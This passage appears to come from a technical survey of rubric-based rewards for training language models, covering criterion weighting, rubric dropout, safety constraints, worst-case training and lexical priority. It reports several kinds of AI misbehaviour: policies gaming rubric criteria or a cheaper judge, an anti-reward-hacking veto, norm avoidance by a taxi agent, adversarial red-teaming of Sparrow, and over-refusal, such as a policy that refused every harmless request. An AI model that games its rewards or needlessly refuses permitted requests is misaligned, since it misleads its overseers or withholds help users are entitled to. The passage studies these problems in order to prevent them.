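A rough calculation suggests why GDPO needed such a low weight. Suppose half of sixteen answers are correct and one of the correct answers is too long. That answer gets +1 for correctness, but because it is the only long one, its normalised length score is −3.87 (using the population standard deviation). With a length weight of 0.5, its total is −0.94, so training still discourages it. At 0.25, the total is +0.03. As long answers become rarer, separate normalisation increases the penalty on each one, which offsets much of the reduction in weight. Ordinary GRPO can also cancel a small weight entirely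 when no answer in the group is correct, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The researchers instead rewarded length only when the answer was correct, the same condition as in Li and colleagues' TAG. The table gives the results on AIME.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
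| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the condition raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to slightly above the untrained model's, and most answers stayed within the length limit. More answers exceeded the limit than without the condition, because a wrong answer no longer earns any reward for being short.

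The researchers sampled sixteen answers to each problem, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 4.6 points is less than a problem and a half. On the four other mathematics tests, the change ranged from −0.4 to +1.9 points. The more useful finding may be that the length reward's weight had a predictable effect once the reward depended on correctness. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, whereas the same change to the unconditional reward had erratic effects.

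### Weights that follow the policy

A fixed weight also ignores how much the policy can currently learn from a criterion. In most of the cases that *RuACT* examined, the policy could learn nothing. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a criterion's importance from how much the current policy can learn from it. Their method, POW3R, measures success with the human weights, but during training it shifts weight towards the criteria on which the sampled answers currently differ.

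*CompoWorld* takes a different approach and favours criteria that the policy often fails. *CompoWorld* (2026), a study of training general-purpose agents, gives criterion j the share

αⱼ = (λ + 1 − pⱼ) / (the sum of λ + 1 − pₖ over all criteria k)

where pⱼ is the share of attempts that pass it and λ is a constant that keeps the weight of a fully mastered criterion above zero. The table compares these adjustments for a group of sixteen answers. Each figure is relative to a criterion that eight answers pass, and the last column assumes λ = 0.1.

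| Answers that pass | Plain average | Separate normalisation | Proportional to variance | Proportional to shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 1 | 2.07 | 0.23 | 1.73 |
| 8 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 of 16 | 1 | 2.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The fourth column uses the variance of the verdicts, p(1−p), which is how *Rubric Dropout* describes POW3R's adjustment. POW3R also accounts for the human weights and the balance between categories, so the column shows only the direction of the change. That direction is unhelpful for a criterion such as the ambulance. When one answer in sixteen mentions it, weighting by variance gives it about a quarter of the influence of a criterion that half the answers pass.

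Weighting by shortfall gives the ambulance criterion more influence, but not enough. If half of the answers pass each of the other nineteen criteria, its share of the reward rises from 5% to 8.3%. That makes its weight 1.73 times that of each other criterion, while the chest-pain example needs a ratio of 6. The ratio rises as the other criteria become routine, reaching 6.4 once fifteen of the sixteen answers pass each of them, but by then the policy has spent much of its training on headings and antacids. The rule also gives the same extra weight to an obscure drug interaction that the policy seldom mentions, and *CompoWorld* acknowledges that it can't help with a criterion that every attempt fails.

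Results for POW3R are mixed. Tyagi and colleagues compared it with the ordinary weighted reward on two datasets and three starting models. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, including on the share of prompts where an answer met every required criterion. It also reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* used POW3R as a baseline. In that study, POW3R averaged 0.9 points above plain GRPO, and the study's own method averaged 0.8 points above POW3R.

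*Rubric Dropout*, which shares two authors with the POW3R paper, found the opposite on HealthBench Hard. Graded by Claude Sonnet, the policy trained with POW3R averaged 27.0% between steps 400 and 600, while the policy trained with unchanged weights averaged 28.2%. The cheaper judge used in training also wrongly passed more criteria for the POW3R policy, 42.2% compared with 40.4%, taking Sonnet's grades as correct. The researchers suspect that a policy learning to game a criterion will pass it in some answers and fail it in others, which is when POW3R gives that criterion more weight. The two policies had about the same best score, 31.0% and 31.2%, so the gap appeared later in training. With one run per version, a gap of 1.2 points is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible for any method that treats disagreement between answers as a sign of something worth learning.

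### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a way to avoid relying on any particular criterion. At each step, the method randomly leaves out a share f of the checklist, keeping at least three criteria, and scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. Averaged over many draws, this only multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − f before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Each draw also adds noise, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion.

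The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse on HealthBench Hard than leaving out none. Dropout barely changed the best score a policy reached there, which was 31.5% with half of the criteria left out and 31.2% with none left out. It mainly helped by slowing the later decline, so in medicine a developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would get much the same result without dropout.

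Duplicate criteria weaken the method because if three ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. Grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out whole groups improved Sonnet's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

However, random omission works against importance weights. Suppose the ambulance criterion has a weight of 20 and the other nineteen have a weight of 1, so that any answer mentioning the ambulance should beat any answer that doesn't. In the half of the steps that include the criterion, answer A, which mentions the ambulance, beats answer B, which doesn't, and gets an advantage of +1. In the other half, B usually wins on the minor criteria, and dividing by the standard deviation raises its advantage to +1 as well. Over many steps, these advantages nearly cancel. A developer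 could avoid this by never leaving out the critical criterion, but *Rubric Dropout* did not test this.

### Giving most weight to an answer's weakest score

The rules so far set one weight for each criterion and apply it to every answer in the group. An alternative is to let each answer's own lowest scores count most. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, add up rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, after passing each through a log-sigmoid:

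r = log σ(r₁ − r₁*) + log σ(r₂ − r₂*) + …, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁* is a reference score for the same prompt. The sigmoid turns the distance from the reference into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the answer is good enough in that respect. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is high only if the answer is likely to be good enough in every respect. This makes the formula a soft version of a logical "and".

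Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrowed a similar idea from economics in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom the first units of a good are extremely valuable and later ones hardly matter. For a utility function f, they require

f′(x) → ∞ as x → 0, and f′(x) → 0 as x → ∞

The logarithm satisfies both. Applying a transformation of this kind to rewards makes training most sensitive to whatever an answer does worst. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that models trained this way were more helpful and less harmful than models trained on a weighted average.

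Suppose a judge gives two new answers to the chest-pain question the following probabilities of being good enough.

| | Ambulance | Antacid | Explanation | Habits | Plain average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | −1.89 |
| Uneven answer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | −3.15 |

The plain average gives a higher score to the answer that almost certainly omits the ambulance, while the sum of logarithms gives a higher score to the other answer. Raising any criterion's score by 0.10 adds 0.025 to the average. In the sum of logarithms, raising the ambulance score from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 1.10, while raising an explanation score from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.15.

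This makes the reward very sensitive to the judge's lowest scores. If a score varies between 0.01 and 0.05, the sum changes by 1.61, slightly more than if the score rose from 0.20 to 0.95. Scores this low may also be the hardest for a judge to tell apart.

Taking the logarithm of each pass/fail verdict isn't useful, because it ranks responses the same way as counting passes. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a developer must first replace 0 with a small number such as 0.01. Each failed criterion then lowers the total by 4.6, and each pass leaves the total unchanged. Any other transformation of single verdicts also gives the same ranking, because a verdict has only two values and the transformation can change only the distance between them.

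To get a soft conjunction from a pass/fail checklist, a developer has to transform something graded, such as the share of criteria met for each concern. On the original chest-pain checklist, answer A met the ambulance criterion but none of the five on habits, and answer B did the reverse. With the same floor of 0.01, A scores −6.03 and B scores −5.63. A is the better answer but still loses, because the formula penalizes ignoring diet and exercise as heavily as ignoring a possible heart attack. Weighting by shortfall alone doesn't distinguish between these omissions, but it means that a small extra weight for importance is enough to correct the ranking. Multiplying the ambulance term by anything above about 1.1 puts A ahead.

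## Safety rules that rarely apply, and strict priority

Changing a criterion's weight has an effect only on prompts whose checklist includes it, and only when some sampled answers pass it and others fail. Many safety rules seldom meet either condition. Suppose a medical chatbot should never tell users to stop a prescribed drug abruptly. The rule matters in 1 prompt in 200, where it is one of twenty equally weighted criteria. Its share of the average reward is

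1/200 × 1/20 = 0.00025

A policy that always broke the rule would therefore score only 0.00025 less than an otherwise identical policy that always followed it. If a policy already followed the rule 99% of the time, perfect compliance would add only 0.0000025.

GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so the other 199 prompts do not shrink the advantages on the one where the rule matters. But few groups of answers provide information about the rule. If the policy breaks it 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a violation with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In a training run on 20,000 prompts, the rule matters in 100, and only about eight of those groups contain a violation. In the rest, every answer follows the rule, so the policy learns nothing about it.

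Even a sampled violation may go unpunished if the answer passes enough of the other nineteen criteria, although a larger weight can prevent that.

The table separates two reasons why informative groups are rare.

| The rule matters in | Broken when it matters | Groups of eight with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 1% | 7.7% |
| 1 prompt in 200 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 1 prompt in 200 | 1% | 0.04% |

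If the rule matters in few prompts but the policy often breaks it there, adding more of those prompts is enough. If the policy seldom breaks the rule even in those prompts, most groups of answers sampled from the added prompts will contain no violation. At a violation rate of 1%, the developer would have to sample 69 answers to a prompt for an even chance of seeing one violation. It then makes more sense to look for prompts or answers where violations are more likely.

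### Attacking one rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence. The researchers wrote 23 separate rules for it, such as not giving financial advice and not making threats. They showed each participant one rule and asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it, which made the rule relevant to the conversation and a violation more likely.

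The researchers used these conversations to train a model that estimates how likely a conversation is to break a particular rule. They also used the conversations as starting points for reinforcement learning, along with hostile questions written by a language model. Training on hostile conversations and rewarding the system for following rules each reduced violations, and combining the two reduced them most. Under deliberate attack, rather than in ordinary use, the final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations.

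Training did not help with every rule. Sparrow remained vulnerable on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. One likely cause is that Glaese and colleagues collected less data on these rules to protect the participants' well-being. They also suspect that web searches turned up convincing support for some bad answers.

Although the researchers collected data rule by rule, the training reward averaged the scores for all the rules. With 23 rules, breaking one lowers that average by at most 1/23, or about 0.04. To choose between finished answers, Glaese and colleagues used a geometric mean, which penalises a single bad score more. If an answer certainly follows 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last, the ordinary mean is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82. They then multiplied the geometric mean by a score between 0 and 1 for how much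 people would like the answer. With a liking score of 0.7, this answer would get 0.57 and beat a fully compliant answer with a liking score of 0.5.

### Choosing the prompts and fitting the weights

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) later combined a set of safety prompts with weights fitted to data. It uses about 6,700 conversations, some ending in a request the model should refuse and others in a harmless request, including ones that only look dangerous. A language model estimates the probability that each of about twenty statements is true of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. The reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness score.

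To choose the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt with a known order of quality. For a dangerous request, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then minimised the average, over pairs of answers to the same prompt, of

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

where R is the total reward, including helpfulness. A pair adds nothing to this average once the better answer leads by at least 1. The fit therefore finds weights large enough to outweigh the helpfulness score, so nobody has to guess a break-even weight. It does so only for the kinds of answers in the fitting data, and training may produce others.

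Researchers who knew the safety policy then compared three models on 353 prompts, 70 of which called for a refusal.

| Training | No forbidden content | No needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based reward gave the best balance, but the model trained with human ratings produced less forbidden content. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic grader found forbidden content in about 4% of answers from the model trained with the rule-based reward and 0.2% of answers from the model trained with human ratings. If the forbidden content is dangerous enough, the model trained with human ratings may be better despite its needless refusals.

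The study also shows how much the choice of prompts matters. More safety prompts made the model safer but slightly more prone to needless refusals. Its replies to requests about self-harm were initially poor in style. The researchers raised the number of these prompts from about a quarter of the number of harmless requests to roughly the same number, and the replies improved because the model encountered the rare behaviour more often. Other safety results did not get worse.

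The reward model can go wrong too when its training data has too few examples of some kind. In an early run with human ratings, the policy achieved a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data, which contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests.

### A limit on average cost

Sparrow and the rule-based rewards both add safety to helpfulness, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out to make safety a constraint instead. They trained one model to give each answer y to a prompt x a reward R(y, x) for helpfulness, and another to give it a cost C(y, x), positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Their goal was to

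maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so guaranteeing this for every possible answer is very hard. Dai and colleagues replaced the condition with a limit on the average,

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

where d is an adjustable safety margin. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same substitution for the same reason. During training, the policy maximises the average reward minus λ times the average cost. The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

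An average limit can hide a rare, severe failure. Suppose each harmless answer has a cost of −1. The policy gives dangerous advice every time the rule about prescribed drugs matters, and each of these answers has a cost of 50. The average cost is

0.995 × (−1) + 0.005 × 50 = −0.745

The policy satisfies the limit with any margin up to 0.745, even though it fails on every prompt where the rule matters. With no margin, each failure would need a penalty above 199 to push the average above zero. Harmless answers to other people's questions offset the dangerous ones, so the compensation happens across prompts instead of across criteria.

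Setting negative costs to zero would remove this credit. A limit of zero on the average cost would then once again forbid any chance of a harmful answer, and a higher limit would permit some harmful answers. Suppose a safe answer has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, a risky answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.05. The best policy gives the risky answer 5% of the time, which is the most the limit permits, because every risky answer adds reward.

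Whether a policy meets the limit also depends on the mix of prompts. If half of them tested the rule about prescribed drugs, the same policy would have an average cost of 24.5, far above the limit. Starting in the second of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, which raises the average cost.

Later work has replaced the average itself. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that it is often inadequate for controlling rare, severe harm, and compares the policy with a reference model instead. For every cost level t, the policy should satisfy

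P(policy's cost > t) ≤ P(reference model's cost > t)

If the reference model failed on half of the prompts about prescribed drugs, a policy that failed on all of them would break this condition. If the reference model also failed on all of them, the same policy could continue, so the condition works only if the reference model is already reasonably safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, HC-RLHF, which replaces the average limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

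### Scoring the worst of several answers

Averages also hide rare failures in testing. HealthBench therefore reports worst-at-k, the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same prompt. If one of ten answers breaks a rule, the average pass rate is 90%, but the worst of five chosen at random passes only half the time, and the worst of all ten always fails.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the measure to 60 clinical cases with ten answers each. Scoring the worst of ten answers instead of a single answer lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B by two thirds, and that of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, by about one third. These models are no longer current, but the drops show how far a model's worst answers can fall below its average.

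Sampling more answers does not help if the test has no prompts where the rule applies. If a rule applies to 1 in 200 prompts, a random set of 60 has only a 26% chance of including one. The study reduced this risk by taking two cases for each of its 30 evaluation items.

Worst-at-k can also miss critical failures when the score is a sum over all the criteria. An answer that breaks one critical rule but passes nineteen minor criteria scores 0.95, so it will rarely be the worst of the ten. To find such failures, a developer should calculate worst-at-k on the critical criterion alone. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports related measures for AI agents: the worst run, the average of the worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs above a threshold.

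### Training against rare bad answers

Developers can also focus training on improving the model's worst answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst fraction α of answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that risk-averse training avoided harmful text better than ordinary training from human feedback.

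If violations earn 0, other answers earn 1 and 1% of answers are violations, the mean is 0.99 and the average of the worst 5% (the CVaR) is 0.80. If violations rose to 2%, the mean would fall by 0.01 and the CVaR by 0.20. But only one answer in 20,000 violates the rule about prescribed drugs, so the worst 5% would average 0.999, and almost all of those answers would be harmless. CVaR is useful here only if the developer first narrows the prompts to those where the rule matters.

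Both methods still need to sample bad answers. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers an answer's probability only when the policy produces it. As the policy improves, it produces fewer bad answers and gets fewer corrections. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad answers that the policy might still give. It aims to sample an answer s with probability proportional to

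p(s) × exp(−βr(s))

where p(s) is the policy's probability of giving the answer, r(s) is its reward and β sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. Training then lowers the policy's probability of giving the answers found, while continuing to raise the average reward in the usual way.

Suppose 1% of answers are violations, which score 0, while all other answers score 1. With β = 5, the search multiplies the odds of a violation by e⁵, or about 148, so violations make up 60% of its samples. If the reward is instead the average of twenty criteria and a violation lowers it by only 0.05, the same search would raise the share of violations to only about 1.3%. Here too, the critical criterion needs a separate score.

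Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a small model completing the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so they gave it half as many updates to make the comparison fair. They report a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs in their other experiments too. The method addresses rare violations, but the developer still has to supply the rare prompts.

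### Lexical priority

All these methods leave open how much helpfulness should count against safety. Lexical priority answers that no amount of helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, define the order for lists of scores u = (u₁, …, u_d) and v = (v₁, …, v_d), with the most important score first. The list u ranks above v if there is a position k such that

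u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ

Strict priority orders scores the way a dictionary orders words, by the first place where they differ. Suppose one policy tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance in 95.1% of its answers and meets no minor criteria, while another does so in 95.0% and meets all of them. Their scores are (0.951, 0) and (0.950, 1), so the first policy ranks higher.

This order conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between gambles match the expected value of a single number exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

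- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

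Lexical priority violates only Continuity. To show this, Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an axiom called Safety First, which concerns an unsafe outcome o†. For any gambles p and q over safe outcomes and any probability ε > 0, it requires that

εo† + (1 − ε)p is worse than q

Now let p be better than q. Any mixture of p and o† that includes some chance of o† is worse than q, and the only other mixture is p itself, which is better. No mixture is exactly as good as q, so Continuity fails.

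A very large penalty cannot reproduce such preferences because, as with the large weights on the ambulance criterion, a small enough risk would still be worth taking.

Replacing the expected value with a more complicated formula does not help either. Suppose safety s and helpfulness h can each take any value from 0 to 1, and a function f assigns every pair a real number that preserves the strict-priority order. For each s, f(s, 1) would be greater than f(s, 0), so the interval between them would contain at least one fraction. The intervals for different values of s could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are uncountably many values of s and only countably many fractions, so no such function exists. This argument does not apply when the number of possible scores is finite, which is why a weight of 20 could correctly rank single answers to the chest-pain question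 but not policies.

In 1954 Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can still be represented by expected values if each outcome gets a list of numbers compared lexically. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough when there is only one kind of unsafe outcome. A safe outcome gets (0, its usefulness) and an unsafe one gets (−1, 0). The person then prefers the gamble with the higher probability of safety, and compares usefulness only if those probabilities are equal.

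In the example with an allowance of 0.05, lexical priority always selects the safe answer. A constraint with an allowance of zero would do the same. But when no available policy is perfectly safe, that constraint has no solution, while lexical priority still selects the safest policy. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps few practical objectives are impossible to trade off, and that a single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known setting.

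### Learning with ordered objectives

Researchers have trained agents on ordered objectives since the 1990s. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) gives the example of a donkey standing between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate to eat, someone may steal the food from the other. The main objective is to eat enough to survive, and the secondary one is to prevent theft. If the food score were the total amount eaten, policies would almost never tie on it, so the theft objective would have no influence. The paper therefore caps the food score at the amount needed for survival. All policies that keep the donkey alive then tie, and the number of thefts decides between them.

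Gábor and colleagues tested the method on noughts and crosses, with not losing as the main objective and finishing quickly as the secondary one. The method did better than learning from the main objective alone, but mostly because the secondary objective led the program to try more moves. Learning from the main objective alone worked about as well once the researchers made the program explore.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms. Value-based algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually earn on each objective. They keep the actions whose estimate on the top objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filter those by the next objective, and so on. Suppose three actions have estimates of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.70 for safety, the top objective, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for usefulness.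 With τ = 0.02, the algorithm keeps the first two and chooses the second because it is more useful.

Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge to a lexically optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and the learning rates shrink suitably. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. In the example, the tolerance would have to be below 0.01, and the algorithm would then choose the first action. The researchers call this condition quite strong, since a developer usually cannot know the smallest difference in advance. The proof therefore applies only when the tolerance is too small to permit any real trade.

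For larger tolerances, they prove that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, because small concessions can add up over many steps.

Policy-based algorithms are closer to how developers train language models, since they adjust the policy's probabilities directly. If K₁ and K₂ measure performance on the two objectives and k₁ is the level already reached on the first, the algorithm solves

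maximise K₂ subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ

with τ shrinking towards zero. Like Safe RLHF, it uses a multiplier that rises when the constraint fails. The difference is that the developer does not set the limit in advance, because it comes from the best level that training has reached. The algorithm learns both objectives at once but adjusts to the lower one more slowly. It converges under the same conditions as the ordinary algorithm it builds on, and may likewise find only a local optimum.

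Skalse and colleagues compared their lexical algorithms with constrained methods on three simulated control tasks, running each ten times. In the task of crossing a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based agent was the safest but never earned any reward. The two policy-based agents were about as safe as most of the constrained ones and earned the most reward. At a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the lexical agents still learned to reach their destination more often. The researchers see this as failing gracefully, but it is worrying for a safety rule because an agent that cannot improve on the top objective still pursues the lower one.

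### Thresholds and slack

Strict priority lets a trivial gain in safety outweigh everything else, as the ambulance example with 95.1% and 95.0% showed. Measurement error makes this worse. If two policies both mention the ambulance in exactly 95% of answers and a developer tests each on 1,000 answers, the two counts will match only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, chance decides which policy ranks higher and the minor criteria have no influence.

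Developers can create more ties with a threshold or with slack. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a journey. A threshold requires arriving within 30 minutes, while slack allows a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest one possible. With a threshold, scores above τᵢ on objective i all count as τᵢ, and the lexical comparison uses

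(min(u₁, τ₁), …, min(u_{d−1}, τ_{d−1}), u_d)

The last objective has no threshold. If the threshold for mentioning the ambulance is 99.9%, policies that mention it 99.95% and 99.92% of the time tie, and the one that meets more minor criteria ranks higher.

A threshold also stops some policies from winning on safety by doing nothing. Under strict priority, a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines beats a helpful one that is safe 99.95% of the time. With a threshold of 99.9%, both are safe enough, so the helpful one wins. If no helpful policy can reach the threshold, the chatbot that refuses still wins.

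Checking a threshold can take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a policy breaks a rule in less than 0.1% of relevant answers, a developer needs about 3,000 such answers with no violations. If the rule matters in 1 prompt in 200, that would take about 600,000 ordinary prompts, so the developer would have to collect relevant prompts separately.

Slack does not require an absolute standard and handles measurement error well. With a slack of 2 percentage points, the two equally safe policies in the 1,000-answer test would tie about 96% of the time. But comparing policies in pairs with slack can produce a cycle in which every policy loses to another. Suppose policies A, B and C mention the ambulance in 95%, 94% and 93% of answers and meet 50%, 60% and 70% of the minor criteria. With a slack of 1.5 points, B beats A and C beats B on the minor criteria, yet A beats C on mentioning the ambulance.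 Measuring slack from the safest available policy, A, avoids the cycle by ruling out C and selecting B. The developer must keep A as the standard, however, because measuring from each newly selected policy would allow safety to decline a little further every time.

Learning with thresholds is also harder than stating them. Tercan and Prabhu found that value-based algorithms often perform very poorly, even on the common problem of reaching a goal by a good route. These algorithms choose each step using only the current position, but the best step can also depend on what the agent has already earned. On a 30-minute journey, for example, a scenic detour is acceptable only if enough time remains. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy to improve the most important unmet objective without reducing those above it.

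Clear priorities do not stop an agent from gaming the rules. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained simulated taxis with a form of lexical selection and describes a problem called norm avoidance. For instance, an agent may change the situation so that a rule no longer applies instead of following it.

The experiments with these lexical methods used games and simple simulations, so they do not show how well strict priority would work for a language model. Among the language-model methods described here, Safe RLHF comes closest to strict priority, but it permits any trade that keeps the average cost within the limit. A developer could adapt it by training on the critical criterion first, then adding the minor ones with a limit on the critical criterion set just below the level already reached. The order would matter, because in Li and colleagues'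 mathematics experiments a similar multiplier could not restore correct answers once the policy had stopped producing worked solutions.

Even then, strict priority would not solve the sampling problem. In more than 92% of the groups where the rule about prescribed drugs matters, all eight answers follow it. The answers tie on the top objective, so the minor criteria alone determine what the policy learns from those groups.

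## Gates and vetoes

A veto gives one criterion priority without a new training algorithm. The developer keeps the ordinary checklist score but multiplies it by zero when an answer fails the critical criterion. In the chest-pain example, answer A mentions the ambulance and keeps its 0.50, while answer B, which doesn't, drops from 0.75 to 0. The developer doesn't need to work out a break-even weight, because no number of minor passes can raise B's score above 0.

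This ranks single answers correctly, but a policy can still make the trade across many answers. Under a veto, the expected reward is the probability of mentioning the ambulance times the average score of the answers that do. Suppose a policy always mentions the ambulance and meets nine minor criteria, scoring 10/20. If training adds two minor passes, each answer that mentions the ambulance scores 12/20, and the policy could omit the ambulance from one answer in six before its expected reward fell below the original 0.50. With a weight of 20 on the ambulance and no veto, the limit would be one in ten. A veto falls short of lexical priority because it removes only the score an answer would otherwise have earned, which is a weak deterrent when that score is low.

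### What cancels the reward

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. Their checklists separate essential criteria, which cover what the question asks for, from additional ones, such as intermediate steps. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1

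r = the weighted sum of all the scores otherwise

An answer can therefore keep its reward if it is only partly right on one essential point, but not if it is only partly right on two. The gate prevents additional criteria from making up for essential failures, as they could in a plain sum. The reward is also zero if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group before applying the gate, because some raw scores are too close together to separate the answers. Suppose three answers copy a line of text from an image and score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for accuracy. If all three are above the passing threshold, stretching turns these scores into 0.50, 0.78 and 1, so the second answer counts as only partly right. If the second answer is also reduced to partly right on another essential criterion, it earns nothing, although it would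 have kept its reward in a group without the better answer.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) use the veto more narrowly in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, for a criterion that detects reward hacking. They wrote this criterion after the first training runs by examining answers with suspiciously high rewards and classifying the tricks they found. The veto is one of four additions to a weighted sum. The others reduce the value of further gains on a criterion that already scores well, account for criteria that help or hinder one another, and widen the score differences between the best answers. They report that the anti-hacking criterion prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. Their final model gained an average of 5.2 points over seven tests, but this reflects the whole training recipe, not just the veto.

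The strictest rule makes every criterion a veto. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if an answer meets the whole checklist and 0 otherwise. They used this rule to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, where a user may reasonably expect the model to respect every condition.

### Vetoes compared with averages

He et al. also trained the model with the share of criteria met as the reward, and with an equal mixture of the two rewards. Their test has 1,645 conversations with expert-written checklists. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

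| Training reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports an average of 55.7 for the mixture and describes it as an intermediate result, but the three columns average 52.8, slightly below the plain share. The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but it has an advantage because the test applies the same rule. The plain share had erratic results, lowering the score on complex requests by 11 points and raising the score on instructions from earlier turns by 13. With one figure per version, the 4.5-point gap between the all-or-nothing and plain share averages is only moderate evidence for the stricter reward.

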